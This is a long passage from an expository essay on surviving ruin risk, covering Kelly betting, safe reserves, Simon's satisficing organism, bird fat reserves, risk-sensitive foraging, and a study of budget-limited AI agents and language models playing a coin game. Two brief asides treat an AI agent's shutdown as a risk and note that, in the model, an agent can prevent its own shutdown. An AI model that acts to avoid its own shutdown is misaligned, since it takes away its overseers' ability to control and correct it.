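Sudden losses are harder to allow for. Thorp applied the continuous formula to shares in the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, and the optimum was to borrow enough to hold shares worth 6.22 times the investor's own money. He advised against doing so. In October 1987 the American stock market fell 23% in a day, and a fall of that size in Berkshire would have cost such an investor 143% of what they had. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly and investors adjust their holdings continuously, so their wealth never reaches zero. An agent that treats ruin as infinitely bad can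 still be ruined if its model leaves out the event that causes it.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor who plays for long enough will almost certainly end up ahead of anyone who bets differently, but he denied that this gives everyone a reason to bet that way. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011, first published in 1979), he wrote that such a bettor would probably beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". Someone with different tastes may care more about the rare cases in which they finish far behind, or far ahead.

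If an agent values a fortune of *w* at −1/*w*, the value never rises above zero, however rich the agent gets. Going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much to it as going from 2 units to an unlimited fortune, and it still treats having nothing as infinitely bad. At *p* = 0.55 its best stake is 5%, almost exactly half the Kelly fraction, however many bets it plans to make. The Kelly stake of 10% would almost certainly leave it richer in the long run, but it values the extra money too little to risk the larger losses from a bad run.

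Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain such choices in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. For a class of investors that includes this agent, the best policy over a long period is Kelly's rule applied to distorted odds. The agent that values wealth at −1/*w* stakes what a Kelly bettor would stake if *p* were 0.525. The chance of winning 52.5% or fewer of 10,000 bets is less than one in a million, but such runs reduce the agent's expected value so much that they determine its stake. For investors less averse to risk than a Kelly bettor, improbably good runs have the same influence. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should let such remote possibilities decide what they do.

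Kelly had already conceded part of Samuelson's point, writing that if the game ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) makes the stronger reply that the logarithm measures how fast one person's money grows over time and doesn't express a taste. An average over all possible outcomes, by contrast, includes fortunes that this person will almost certainly never see. Peters also argues that people who are free to choose any utility function can use one to justify recklessness.

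That is a good answer to someone who wants to stake everything for a high average, but a weak one to an agent that wants only enough, because such an agent has no use for faster growth.

### The danger zone and the safe region

In 1997, Sid Browne studied an investor who has to withdraw money at a fixed rate forever, perhaps to cover living costs or a debt. The investor can hold shares or a risk-free asset that pays a constant return. *Maximising Survival, Growth, and Goal Reaching Under Borrowing Constraints* (2012) summarises the result. The investor can be certain of avoiding bankruptcy only above a certain level of wealth, in the safe region. In the danger zone below it, every investment strategy carries some risk of bankruptcy.

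Suppose the investor withdraws 4 units a year and the riskless asset pays 2%. With 200 units they can live on the interest forever, so the safe region starts at 200. An investor who needed only 2 units a year would be safe with 100.

In the danger zone, avoiding all risk makes ruin certain. Someone who has 100 units and takes no risk earns 2 in the first year and has to withdraw 4. The next year they earn less, and after about 35 years the money is gone. They must buy shares to have any chance of making the money last forever.

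Suppose shares return 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. Let *V*(*x*) be the best available chance of never running out, starting from *x* units, and let *s* be the amount held in shares. Over a short time, the investor's wealth changes at an average rate of 0.02*x* − 4 + 0.04*s*, with a variance of 0.04*s*². Under the best policy, the chance of survival should stay level on average from one moment to the next, and under any other it should fall. In symbols, the largest value that

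(0.02*x* − 4 + 0.04*s*)*V*′ + 0.02*s*²*V*″

takes for any *s* must be zero, where *V*′ is the slope of *V* and *V*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The solution is

*V*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*/200)².

With this *V*, the expression above is a negative number times the square of *s* − (200 − *x*), so it is zero when *s* = 200 − *x* and negative otherwise. The investor should therefore hold shares worth 200 − *x*, their shortfall from 200. With other returns, the right amount is some other multiple of the shortfall.

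| Wealth | Years until ruin without shares | Best amount in shares | Chance of ruin with best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 150 | 56% |
| 100 | 35 | 100 | 25% |
| 150 | 69 | 50 | 6.25% |
| 180 | 115 | 20 | 1% |
| 200 | never | 0 | 0 |

An investor with 50 units should borrow another 100 to buy shares. This assumes that somebody will lend to a person who is more likely than not to go bankrupt. Without a loan, the investor's chances are worse.

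A Kelly bettor facing the same returns would put all their money in shares, whether they had 20 units or 20,000. The investor in the danger zone instead buys more shares as they get poorer and sells them as they approach safety. This investor resembles a roulette player who needs a fixed sum and has to play boldly. But shares have favourable odds and the investor has no deadline, so they can reduce the risk as their wealth grows.

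Because they reduce it in proportion to the shortfall, the shortfall typically halves about every 17 years with these returns, and they never quite reach 200. Browne found that, as a result, no policy gives the best possible chance of reaching the safe region, though the investor can get as close to that chance as they like by aiming slightly above 200. *Theory of Dynamic Portfolio Choice for Survival Under Uncertainty* considers a similar investor who can change their holdings only once per period, and proves that a policy with the best chance of permanent survival does exist.

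Desperate agents don't always have a reason to gamble. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson imagined someone at the bare minimum of subsistence, for whom any loss would be close to infinitely bad. This person might refuse every option that could involve a loss, even a long series of bets that would almost certainly pay. Refusing lets them survive, whereas doing nothing would ruin the investor with 100 units.

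Browne's investor turns to growth once they have 200 units. With 250, for example, they could keep 200 in the riskless asset and apply Kelly's rule to the other 50. A satiable investor who needs only 4 units a year has no reason to do this, or to save any more, because 200 units already gives them all the safety and consumption they want.

A higher penalty for ruin can't take them past that point. Suppose, as before, that each unit of reserves costs 0.01 to set aside at the start, and ruin costs *L*. The best reserve is 180 units when *L* is 10, 198 when it is 100, and 199.8 when it is 1,000. It stays below 200 however large *L* becomes. The gambler's best reserve also grew slowly with the loss from ruin, but it had no upper limit.

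### When a finite amount is enough

All of this depends on the riskless asset. Suppose the investor can hold only shares, with the same 6% average return and 20% standard deviation, and still has to withdraw 4 units a year. A standard result about the total cost of such withdrawals gives the chance of ruin from *x* units as

1 − (1 + *a*)*e*⁻ᵃ, where *a* = 200/*x*.

With 200 units, the investor now has a 26% chance of ruin, even though shares earn on average three times as much as the riskless asset did. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 1,350 units, and to 0.1% about 4,400. No finite sum reduces it to zero, because a long enough run of bad years can exhaust any fortune.

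Without a riskless asset, the best reserve grows without limit as the penalty for ruin rises. If each unit still costs 0.01 to set aside, the best reserve is about 1,520 units for a penalty of 1,000 and about 15,800 for a penalty of a million. With the riskless asset, both reserves were just under 200. The investor's need and dread of ruin are the same as before, but they keep accumulating because they no longer have anywhere safe to put the money.

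A finite sufficient amount therefore exists only if some asset or mix of assets is certain to pay what the agent needs for as long as necessary. Few real assets are that reliable. If the interest rate fell permanently from 2% to 1%, the investor would need 400 units, and at zero interest no sum would last forever. Inflation can have the same effect on an investor whose needs rise with prices. An investor who can't rule out such changes doesn't know where the safe region begins, and so has a reason to keep saving beyond 200.

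Some dangers make the safe region unreachable. If the investor has a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything, perhaps through war or confiscation, their chance of ruin within a century is about 9.5%, whether they hold 200 units or 200 million. A machine has the same problem with shutdown, since a fund that pays its electricity bill forever doesn't stop anyone from switching it off.

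## The animal that needs only enough food

No animal can secure its food supply permanently. One that has eaten enough today will be hungry again tomorrow, so it has to survive one search for food after another. The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon modelled this problem in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), which introduced the word "satisfice".

### Simon's organism

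Simon's organism needs only food and can do only three things: explore, eat and rest. Its world is mostly bare, with a few heaps of food scattered at random, each big enough for a meal. It can see a short way ahead and store a limited amount of energy. When it is hungry, it wanders until it sees a heap, goes straight there and eats. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* describes the organism's aspiration level as the minimum energy it needs to survive. It explores when its energy is below that level and rests when its energy is above it.

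To work out the chance of starving, Simon turned this world into a maze. Let *p* be the share of junctions that have food, *b* the number of paths leading on from each junction, and *v* the number of moves ahead that the organism can see. Each move brings *n* = *b*ᵛ new junctions into view, and the chance that none of them has food is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a full store lasts *H* moves, the organism must see food within *m* = *H* − *v* moves, because it needs another *v* moves to get there. Its chance of starving before the next meal is therefore

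(1 − *p*)ᵐⁿ.

In Simon's example, 1 junction in 10,000 has food, and 10 paths lead on from each junction. The organism sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot food. Each move reveals 1,000 new junctions, and the chance that at least one has food is nearly 10%. Simon put the chance of starving at about 1 in 10,000, though his formula gives a figure closer to 1 in 22,000. The table applies the formula to other combinations of sight and storage.

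| Moves ahead it can see | Moves in which to spot food | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 37% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 3 | 133 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 4 | 100 | less than 1 in 10⁴³ |

The organism takes the first meal it sees. It never compares heaps of food, plans a route or estimates odds, but it almost never starves if it can see moderately far and store a moderate amount of food.

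The average search in Simon's example takes 10 or 11 moves, so a full store lasts for nine or ten searches. Simon showed that a similar ratio holds more generally. For the chance of starving to stay at 1 in 10,000, the store has to last about nine times as long as the average search, plus the time needed to reach the food. Cutting the risk by another factor of ten requires enough extra storage for about 2.3 average searches. The gambler with an advantage could reduce the risk of ruin at a similar rate by holding more money.

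These risks are per meal, so they accumulate over a lifetime. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, an organism that has to find 10,000 meals has a 63% chance of starving at some point. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a risk per meal of 1 in a million, and therefore a store that lasts for about 14 average searches instead of nine. This organism needs only a modest safety margin, even over a whole lifetime.

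Much of the organism's safety comes from its surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's work on bounded rationality, which explains how agents with limited knowledge and computing power make decisions. In this environment, food turns up independently from place to place, so only a run of bad luck makes a search long. A hard winter, though, can remove food everywhere at once. If one search in 1,000 fell in a famine that outlasted a full store of food, the chance of starving would be at least 1 in 1,000, however far the organism could see.

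Sight also uses no energy in Simon's model. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) simulates foragers whose metabolism depends on how far away they can detect food. When that distance is much shorter than the gaps between food, a slight increase shortens the forager's life, because the forager burns more energy without finding food any more efficiently.

Simon later turned the maze into fiction. *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reprints "The Apple", about a man named Hugo who lives alone in a castle of countless rooms, a few of which contain a laid table. At first Hugo eats whatever he finds. He searches for about three hours a day and walks past any table he finds when he isn't hungry. As his one precaution, he sometimes looks for a dining room before going to bed so that breakfast will be close by.

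Then he develops a taste for white bread and ripe olives, and spends nearly all his waking hours searching. Being this fussy could endanger him. By the formula, if Simon's organism accepted only one heap in five, its chance of starving before the next meal would rise from 1 in 22,000 to about 14%. Hugo avoids this danger because he becomes less fussy when he is desperate. He once turns down four tables in a row, then hurries on for three hours and eats at a fifth that is no better. A satisficer with high standards can still be fairly safe if its aspiration level falls soon enough as its reserves run down.

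### Why small birds are not fatter

Simon's organism can carry a full store without any disadvantage, but a bird has to fly with its reserves. A great tit, a common European songbird weighing about 18 grams, puts on fat during a winter's day and burns it overnight. More fat would protect it against a bad day's feeding, yet small birds often carry less than we would expect if starvation were the only danger.

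Steven Lima offered an explanation in *Predation risk and unpredictable feeding conditions* (1986), and John McNamara and Alasdair Houston developed it in *The value of fat reserves and the tradeoff between starvation and predation* (1990). Fat protects a bird from hunger but makes it easier for predators to catch, because a heavy bird may be slower to escape and has to spend more time feeding in the open to build and maintain its reserves. The best level of fat balances the risk of starving against the risk of being caught.

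Suppose the bird is certain to starve during a winter if it has no fat, and each unit of fat halves that chance but adds half a percentage point to the chance that a hawk catches it. The seventh unit is worth carrying because it cuts the chance of starving by about 0.8 points, more than it adds to the risk from hawks, but the eighth cuts it by only 0.4 points, which is less than it adds. Suppose also that when food is unpredictable, it takes two units of fat to halve the chance of starving. The table shows the reserve with the lowest total risk in each case, ignoring the small overlap between the two risks.

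| Conditions | Best reserve | Chance of starving | Added chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable food | 7.1 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Unpredictable food | 12.2 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Predictable food, three times the danger from hawks | 5.5 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Predictable food, a tenth of the danger from hawks | 10.4 | 0.07% | 0.5% |

The bird with unpredictable food is fatter than the first bird and also more likely to starve, so a large reserve can be a sign of danger. In every row, the bird is more likely to be killed because of its fat than to starve. The fat is still worth carrying, because being thinner would raise the bird's risk of starving more than being quicker would lower its risk of being killed.

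The best reserve in this example doesn't depend on how bad it is to die. The gambler paid for reserves with money, so a larger loss from ruin justified a larger reserve. The bird lowers its risk of starving by accepting a higher risk of being eaten, and either would kill it. If death were a thousand times worse, both risks would matter a thousand times more, and the best reserve would stay at 7.1 units. The severity of death affects the best reserve only if fat also has drawbacks that don't kill, such as less time for courtship.

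### Fat birds and missing hawks

Changes in Britain's sparrowhawk population after 1950 created something close to an experiment on this trade-off. Sparrowhawks, the main predators of great tits, declined dramatically, largely because of pesticides, and later recovered. *Predation risk and the cost of being fat* (Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins, 1995) compared the body mass of great tits across these decades, using mass as a rough measure of fat. The tits were heavier while sparrowhawks were absent and lighter again when the hawks returned. Wrens, which sparrowhawks rarely catch, showed no such change.

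Something besides the hawks could have changed at the same time, because nobody assigned hawks to some woods and not others. More people began feeding garden birds, for example, and a reliable feeder should make a tit leaner. The comparison with wrens doesn't rule this out, because wrens seldom use feeders. But steady growth in garden feeding would not make tits heavier first and lighter later, so the rise and fall fits the hawks better.

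Other evidence suggests that birds regulate their fat. Gosler, in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, notes that great tits carry more fat when it is colder, even though they also burn more energy then. If they always stored as much as they could, we would expect them to be thinnest in the cold. Ekman and Hake, in *Monitoring starvation risk* (1990), found that captive greenfinches increased their reserves when feeding became unpredictable. According to *Testing the mass-dependent predation hypothesis* (2003), blackbirds that feed at a relatively high rate carry smaller reserves in winter; they can quickly replace what they burn, so they need less stored fat.

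The evidence that fat slows escape is strongest for heavy loads. Kullberg, Fransson and Jakobsson reported in 1996 that blackcaps, which fatten up before migration, took off at an angle about 32% shallower and about 17% slower when carrying fuel equal to 60% of their lean weight. A great tit's mass changes much less in a day. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* reports that flight tests had not shown that short-term mass changes below 10% affect escape. The effect may be too small for such tests to detect yet still matter over a winter of attacks. Some of the danger of building reserves could also come from feeding longer in the open. Hawks can also lead birds to carry more fat, because a bird that keeps having to hide can't count on finishing a meal.

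A bird also has to judge how much food is around. In *Trust your gut*, simulated foragers live in an environment where food is sometimes plentiful and sometimes scarce. Some foragers know which it is, and others estimate it from their successes and failures using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Another group considers only its own reserves and does almost as well as the Bayesian learners, because low reserves are a sign that food has been scarce. Foragers that always assume food is plentiful do very badly in all but trivial conditions. An animal can therefore take sensible precautions by following a simple rule based on its own hunger, without calculating the probability of ruin.

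### Insurance fat in humans

Nettle, Andrews and Bateson applied the same reasoning to people in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (2017). Under their insurance hypothesis, body fat is a buffer against shortages, so people should store more of it when they have reason to think their access to food is uncertain. If the hypothesis is right, this uncertainty can cause obesity even where food is plentiful on average.

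Researchers measure food insecurity with questionnaires about going without enough good food and worrying about running out. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* distinguishes it from a chronic lack of energy, which would leave nothing to store as fat. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which food-insecure people had 21% higher odds of being overweight or obese overall, and food-insecure women in high-income countries had about 50% higher odds. Nettle and colleagues, who pooled 125 studies, found the link to be robust only among women in high-income countries.

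This pattern is a problem for the hypothesis because a general human adaptation to uncertain food ought to show up in men and children too, and poorer countries should provide many of the clearest cases. One possible reply is that people in poorer countries often don't have enough spare food to put on fat. Nettle and colleagues concluded that insurance alone cannot explain the distribution of obesity but may be an important part of the explanation.

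Later studies conflict on whether severe food insecurity is associated with obesity. *Food Insecurity and Adolescent Obesity in the United States* found that moderate food insecurity raised the odds of obesity by 48%, while severe insecurity had no significant association with it. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, from an upper-middle-income country, found a higher risk with severe insecurity and no significant difference between the sexes. The hypothesis can explain either result, depending on whether severely insecure people have enough food to gain weight, and this makes it harder to test.

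The most serious rival explanation is that people with little money gain weight from eating cheap, high-calorie food. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* recounts William Dietz's 1995 report of an obese girl whose family depended on welfare and filled up on such food when money ran short. A family could gain weight this way without responding to uncertainty about food. The study of American adolescents likewise treats poor diet quality as the main pathway. *From pantry to physiology* adds stress hormones and cycles of hunger and overeating, but these may be part of how a body stores fat as insurance, so they aren't necessarily evidence against the hypothesis.

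Experiments with animals can separate the effects of uncertainty from those of diet, because a researcher can make food unpredictable without making it less nutritious. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* describes such experiments with European starlings. In one, food-insecure birds were more motivated to forage but ate less overall. They used energy more efficiently, which could mean they burned less energy or absorbed more from their food.

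If people respond in the same way, food-insecure people could gain weight without eating more, and studies that look only at weight could miss the effect in men. The starling paper cites research that followed children over time and found that girls who became food-insecure gained weight with no change in what they ate, while boys ate less and kept the same weight. Both results are consistent with the body saving energy when food is uncertain. The animal evidence supports the basic mechanism fairly well, but it is still unclear how much human obesity the mechanism explains.

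### When a hungry animal should gamble

Besides choosing how much to store, the animal may also have to choose, late on a winter afternoon, between a place where food is steady and one where it varies. Under the energy budget rule, it should choose the steady place if the average return will keep it alive, and the variable place if it won't. Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested this rule in birds, and David Stephens set it out in *The logic of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (1981).

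Suppose a bird can make ten more visits before dark. One patch always gives it one seed per visit, and another gives two seeds or none with equal probability. Both give ten seeds on average over the ten visits. The table shows the bird's chance of surviving the night when it needs 8 seeds and when it needs 12. In the last column, the bird uses the variable patch only while the steady one would leave it with too few seeds.

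| Seeds needed | Steady patch only | Variable patch only | Switching between patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 38% | 55% |

The bird that needs 12 seeds should gamble until it is two seeds ahead of the average, then go to the steady patch for the rest of the day, because it has no use for a thirteenth seed. Like the roulette player for whom bold play is best, it gambles because anything short of the target is worthless.

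With many visits, total intake follows a roughly normal distribution, and the chance of falling short depends on

(*N* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *N* is the amount the animal needs, *μ* is its average intake and *σ* is the standard deviation. The larger this number, the more likely the animal is to starve. If *μ* is greater than *N*, the number is negative, and reducing *σ* makes it more negative. If *μ* is less than *N*, the number is positive, and increasing *σ* brings it closer to zero. The same fear of starvation can thus make an animal avoid variation or seek it out.

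Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported the first clear support in *An empirical demonstration of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (1980). They offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a fixed number of seeds or a variable number with the same average. Juncos getting enough food to meet their daily needs tended to prefer the fixed number, and those getting less tended to prefer the variable one. Caraco and colleagues (1990) later varied the temperature, which changed how much energy the birds needed. The juncos favoured the variable option at 1°C and the fixed option at 19°C.

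Even plants can show the pattern. In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split the roots of each pea plant between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a supply that varied around the same average. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average was very low, and more in the constant pot when it was high. Plants have no nervous system, so natural selection can apparently produce this kind of behaviour without anything like deliberation.

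The energy budget rule has done much less well across the wider range of experiments. Kacelnik and Bateson's review *Risky Theories* (1996) found that most animals avoid variation in the amount of food and prefer variation in how long they must wait for it. Hunger often doesn't reverse either preference. Kacelnik and El Mouden's *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm* (2013) concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak. The juncos are therefore better evidence that some animals can switch preferences than that animals in general do.

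One reason may be that the rule assumes a single deadline and that any animal that misses it will die. Many laboratory animals are hungry without being close to starving, and a larger animal can often survive a night on too little food. The rule can also be wrong when an animal could die before the deadline. Suppose a bird will die at once unless it finds a seed on its next visit. It would die half the time at the variable patch but survive for now at the steady patch, even if ten visits there would leave it without enough food by dark. The bird does better to take the sure seed first and gamble later, when an empty visit would no longer be fatal.

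People seem to pay attention to the probability of starving, at least in a game. In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, participants chose between gambles framed either as foraging, with a store of energy that could run out, or as casino bets. A model based on the probability of starvation predicted their choices better than standard economic models based on the average and spread of the outcomes. That probability also influenced foragers more than the matching probability of winning nothing influenced casino players. This was so even though the foragers had to work it out from their reserves, the options and the number of steps left, which they did with reasonable accuracy for at least three steps ahead. Nobody in the experiment was in danger of starving, so it shows how people respond to the idea of running out of food and is weaker evidence of how they would act if they really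 were about to run out.

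## The artificial agent that stops when its budget runs out

Under the energy budget rule, a hungry bird gambles only when steady food would leave it short of the energy it needs. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer program can switch between caution and gambling in a similar way, even if its designers give it no preference for or against risk. The program only has to maximise its expected reward and take into account that it will stop for good when its budget reaches zero.

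### The survival bandit

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with random rewards. In a survival bandit, each reward or loss also changes the player's budget, and play ends when the budget reaches zero. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) traces the survival bandit problem to a 2019 paper by Perotto and colleagues. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) assumes that at least one option gives the player some chance of surviving forever. If no single option does, switching between options can't provide that chance either.

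Jarne Ornia and colleagues simplify the problem by telling the agent all the probabilities. They also fix the number of rounds, called the horizon. The agent tries to maximise its total expected reward over those rounds.

Its budget can't go below zero, so an agent with 10 units that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. This is limited liability. If *b* is the budget and *R* is the reward, the agent in effect receives whichever is larger, *R* or −*b*. The value of having a budget of *b* in round *t* is therefore

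*V*ₜ(*b*) = E[max(−*b*, *R*)] + Σ P(*b*′)*V*ₜ₊₁(*b*′).

The first term is the average reward in this round, with losses capped at the budget. It favours options whose worst losses exceed the budget. The second term is the value of the remaining rounds, averaged over the budgets *b*′ the agent might have next. Ruin adds nothing to this term, so the term favours options that the agent is likely to survive.

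An agent that runs out of budget loses exactly the budget it has now, whether it runs out in this round or a later one. Maximising total reward is therefore the same as maximising the average final budget, with ruin counted as zero.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant is helping someone with limited patience. The budget is the person's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise. An extreme, very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise. Without limited liability, the average rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best.

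The table shows what each option is worth to the assistant with one round left.

| Satisfaction | Ask for more detail | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 40 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 100 or more | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |

At a satisfaction of 10, the assistant loses only 10 from either kind of bad answer. The extreme answer goes wrong half as often, so it becomes the best choice, although its bad outcome is five times worse for the person. The assistant prefers it at any satisfaction below 50.

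### When the agent is cautious and when it gambles

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that above some finite budget, the agent chooses the option with the highest average reward (Lemma 1). Their proof uses a budget large enough to cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round, so the agent cannot run out of budget and limited liability no longer protects it from anything.

For the assistant, this guaranteed level is 100 with one round left and 1,000 with ten. The level it needs can be much lower, as the figure of 50 shows. The investor with a riskless asset also had a finite safe level, but that level protected them forever, while the assistant's is finite only because the game ends. An agent that reaches the guaranteed level stops being cautious but keeps accumulating, because more reward is always worth having.

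At low budgets and long horizons, the agent puts safety first. Theorem 1 says that it will choose the option most likely to survive the next round if that option's advantage in survival probability is at least

(reward given up + spread in future value) / highest future value.

The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the remaining rounds could have, depending on the agent's budget. The highest value grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds left, while the spread usually grows more slowly, so with many rounds left even a small advantage in survival is enough for the safer option to win. Theorem 2 gives a similar result for the chance of surviving all the remaining rounds. The safest option wins if its extra chance of survival, multiplied by the current budget, is at least as large as the returns the agent gives up when it survives.

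The horizon can have to be very long before the safer route is better. At a satisfaction of 10, the assistant could ask 11 questions in a row to reach 21, where one dissatisfying moderate answer would no longer end the conversation. It could also get there with one extreme answer and one question, at a 5% risk of ruin. The slow route takes nine more rounds, each of which could otherwise earn about 7, so it gives up about 63. A 5% risk of ruin loses that much on average only if the rest of the conversation would earn about 1,260, or 180 rounds of moderate answers. This rough estimate fits the paper's calculations, in which the assistant stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

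The agent gambles when its budget is low and its horizon is short. Theorem 3 compares the options by their upside, which is their average reward if every bad outcome counts as zero. The upside is 9.5 for the extreme answer, 9 for the moderate one and 1 for a question. If the budget is small enough, the agent chooses the option with the highest upside whenever that upside exceeds the next highest by at least the budget plus an allowance for the future rewards that the gamble puts at risk. The allowance is zero in the last round because no future rewards remain.

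The agent may become cautious or reckless even when these sufficient conditions don't hold. In the last round, the extreme answer's upside is only 0.5 higher than the moderate one's, so Theorem 3 guarantees the gamble only at a satisfaction of 0.5 or less. But the assistant takes the gamble at any satisfaction below 50.

Other models with an absorbing state produce related behaviour. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) studies an agent that bets a fixed fraction of its wealth and has to stop if its wealth falls to a set floor. The results include an abrupt change at a certain horizon and a condition under which apparent risk aversion reverses. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) derives two patterns known from human choices: giving losses more weight than gains, and being cautious about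 gains but willing to gamble over losses. That model's agent is risk-neutral, and the catastrophic state alone produces both patterns. We therefore can't infer an agent's taste for risk from its choices without knowing how close it is to ruin.

### The coin game

The paper's clearest case of gambling is a game with two coins. The safe coin always wins 1. The risky coin wins 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, so its average gain is zero. An agent with unlimited liability would never choose the risky coin.

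Suppose the agent starts with 1 unit and has three rounds. We find its best first choice by working backward from the last round. If its budget *b* is then less than 10, the safe coin leaves it with *b* + 1, while the risky coin leaves it with *b* + 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of (*b* + 10)/2. The risky coin is better if *b* is less than 8.

If the agent flips the safe coin first, it has 2 units and two rounds left. One of its best plans from there is to flip the safe coin again and then gamble with 3 units, which leaves an average of 6.5 units.

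If the agent flips the risky coin first and wins, it has 11 units. Two safe flips would then take it to 13, but gambling again is slightly better on average. If it wins again, it has 21, and a safe last flip makes 22. If it loses, it has 1 unit left, which it can gamble in the last round for an average of 5.5. These two outcomes average 13.75. The agent wins the first flip only half the time, so starting with the risky coin averages 6.875 units, compared with 6.5 for starting with the safe coin.

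The agent that follows this plan runs out of budget 62.5% of the time. If it flipped only the safe coin, it would finish with 4 units for certain.

The same calculation gives the best average final budget for games of other lengths.

| Rounds | Risky coin first | Safe coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.875 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 7.72 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |

With nine or more rounds, the safe coin is the better first choice, because going broke early would make the agent miss too many later payments. The agent may still gamble near the end of the game. In a 12-round game, it flips the safe coin ten times, then gambles with its 11 units when two rounds remain.

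Reserves are also worth less to the agent near the end. With one round left and a budget below 8, it takes a gamble that loses everything half the time, so another unit of budget adds only half a unit to its average final budget. The agent therefore has less reason to build a safety margin, since it may soon gamble it away.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that their model is heavily simplified. It has one resource, known probabilities and an agent that calculates perfectly. A real agent may have several resources and may have to learn the odds by trying options that could ruin it. Running out of budget is also only one way to fail. In the coin game, nobody can switch off an agent that still has money, so it can always prevent its own shutdown by flipping the safe coin.

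### Five language models play the coin game

The paper's appendix includes a small test of whether five language models behave like the agent in the theory. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had 1 unit and had to choose its first coin.

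| Game and instruction | Three reasoning models | Two other models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds, take as long as needed | Risky | Safe |
| 3 rounds, answer fast | Safe | — |
| 10 rounds, take as long as needed | Safe | Safe |

When they had time to think, the reasoning models made the choice the theory predicts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues used the instruction to answer fast as a stand-in for limited rationality, and it made all three choose the safe coin. They say they did not intend the test to give statistically significant results, and leave a thorough experiment for later work.

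The published answers give more reasons for caution. For the three-round game, the answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contain the correct values of 6.875 and 6.5, or values close to them. Claude's answer mentions a careful calculation but doesn't show one, so it could be a lucky guess.

The prompt was also ambiguous. Under its rules, a losing player has to pay 10 and play stops when the money runs out, but the rules don't cover the unpaid 9. If the player still owes it, the safe coin is correct in the three-round game too, and the two non-reasoning models were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ten-round answer counts the loss of 10 in full, while its three-round answer is based on limited liability. Counting the full loss in the three-round game would also favour the safe coin. The two answers therefore differ in how they interpret the rules as well as in the number of rounds.

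We also can't learn much about a player's caution from its first choice in such a short game. A player who flips the safe coin twice and then gambles averages 6.5, only slightly less than the best plan. A researcher would have to let the models play all three rounds to distinguish this player from one who never gambles.

Nobody seems to have replicated the test, but some larger experiments address parts of it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik) compares the risky choices of 20 language models and also reports a contrast between reasoning and conversational models. This makes it more plausible that the split in the coin game was real, though the paper's experiments didn't test the effect of approaching ruin.

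*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models bet until they stopped or went bankrupt. In an investment game with six models, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% when bets were capped at $10 to 46.5% when the cap was $70. A higher cap lets any careless bettor go broke faster, so the increase doesn't show that the models were exploiting limited liability.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a poker experiment in which most models played less often or less aggressively when they had only 500 or 100 chips, though Gemini's play hardly changed. This result is closer to the opposite of the gambling in the coin game. The caution could be the safety-first behaviour that the theory predicts for a long horizon, or a general habit of playing carefully with few chips.

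Choices in simple games may not carry over to real tasks. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) warns that a model's answers to questions about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

### An agent that wants only a fixed amount

The agent in the paper always wants more. Suppose instead that it wants to finish the three-round coin game with at least a certain amount, and that anything less is worthless to it.

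| Amount wanted | Best plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Safe coin three times | 100% |
| 5 to 13 | Risky coin once, safe coin twice | 50% |
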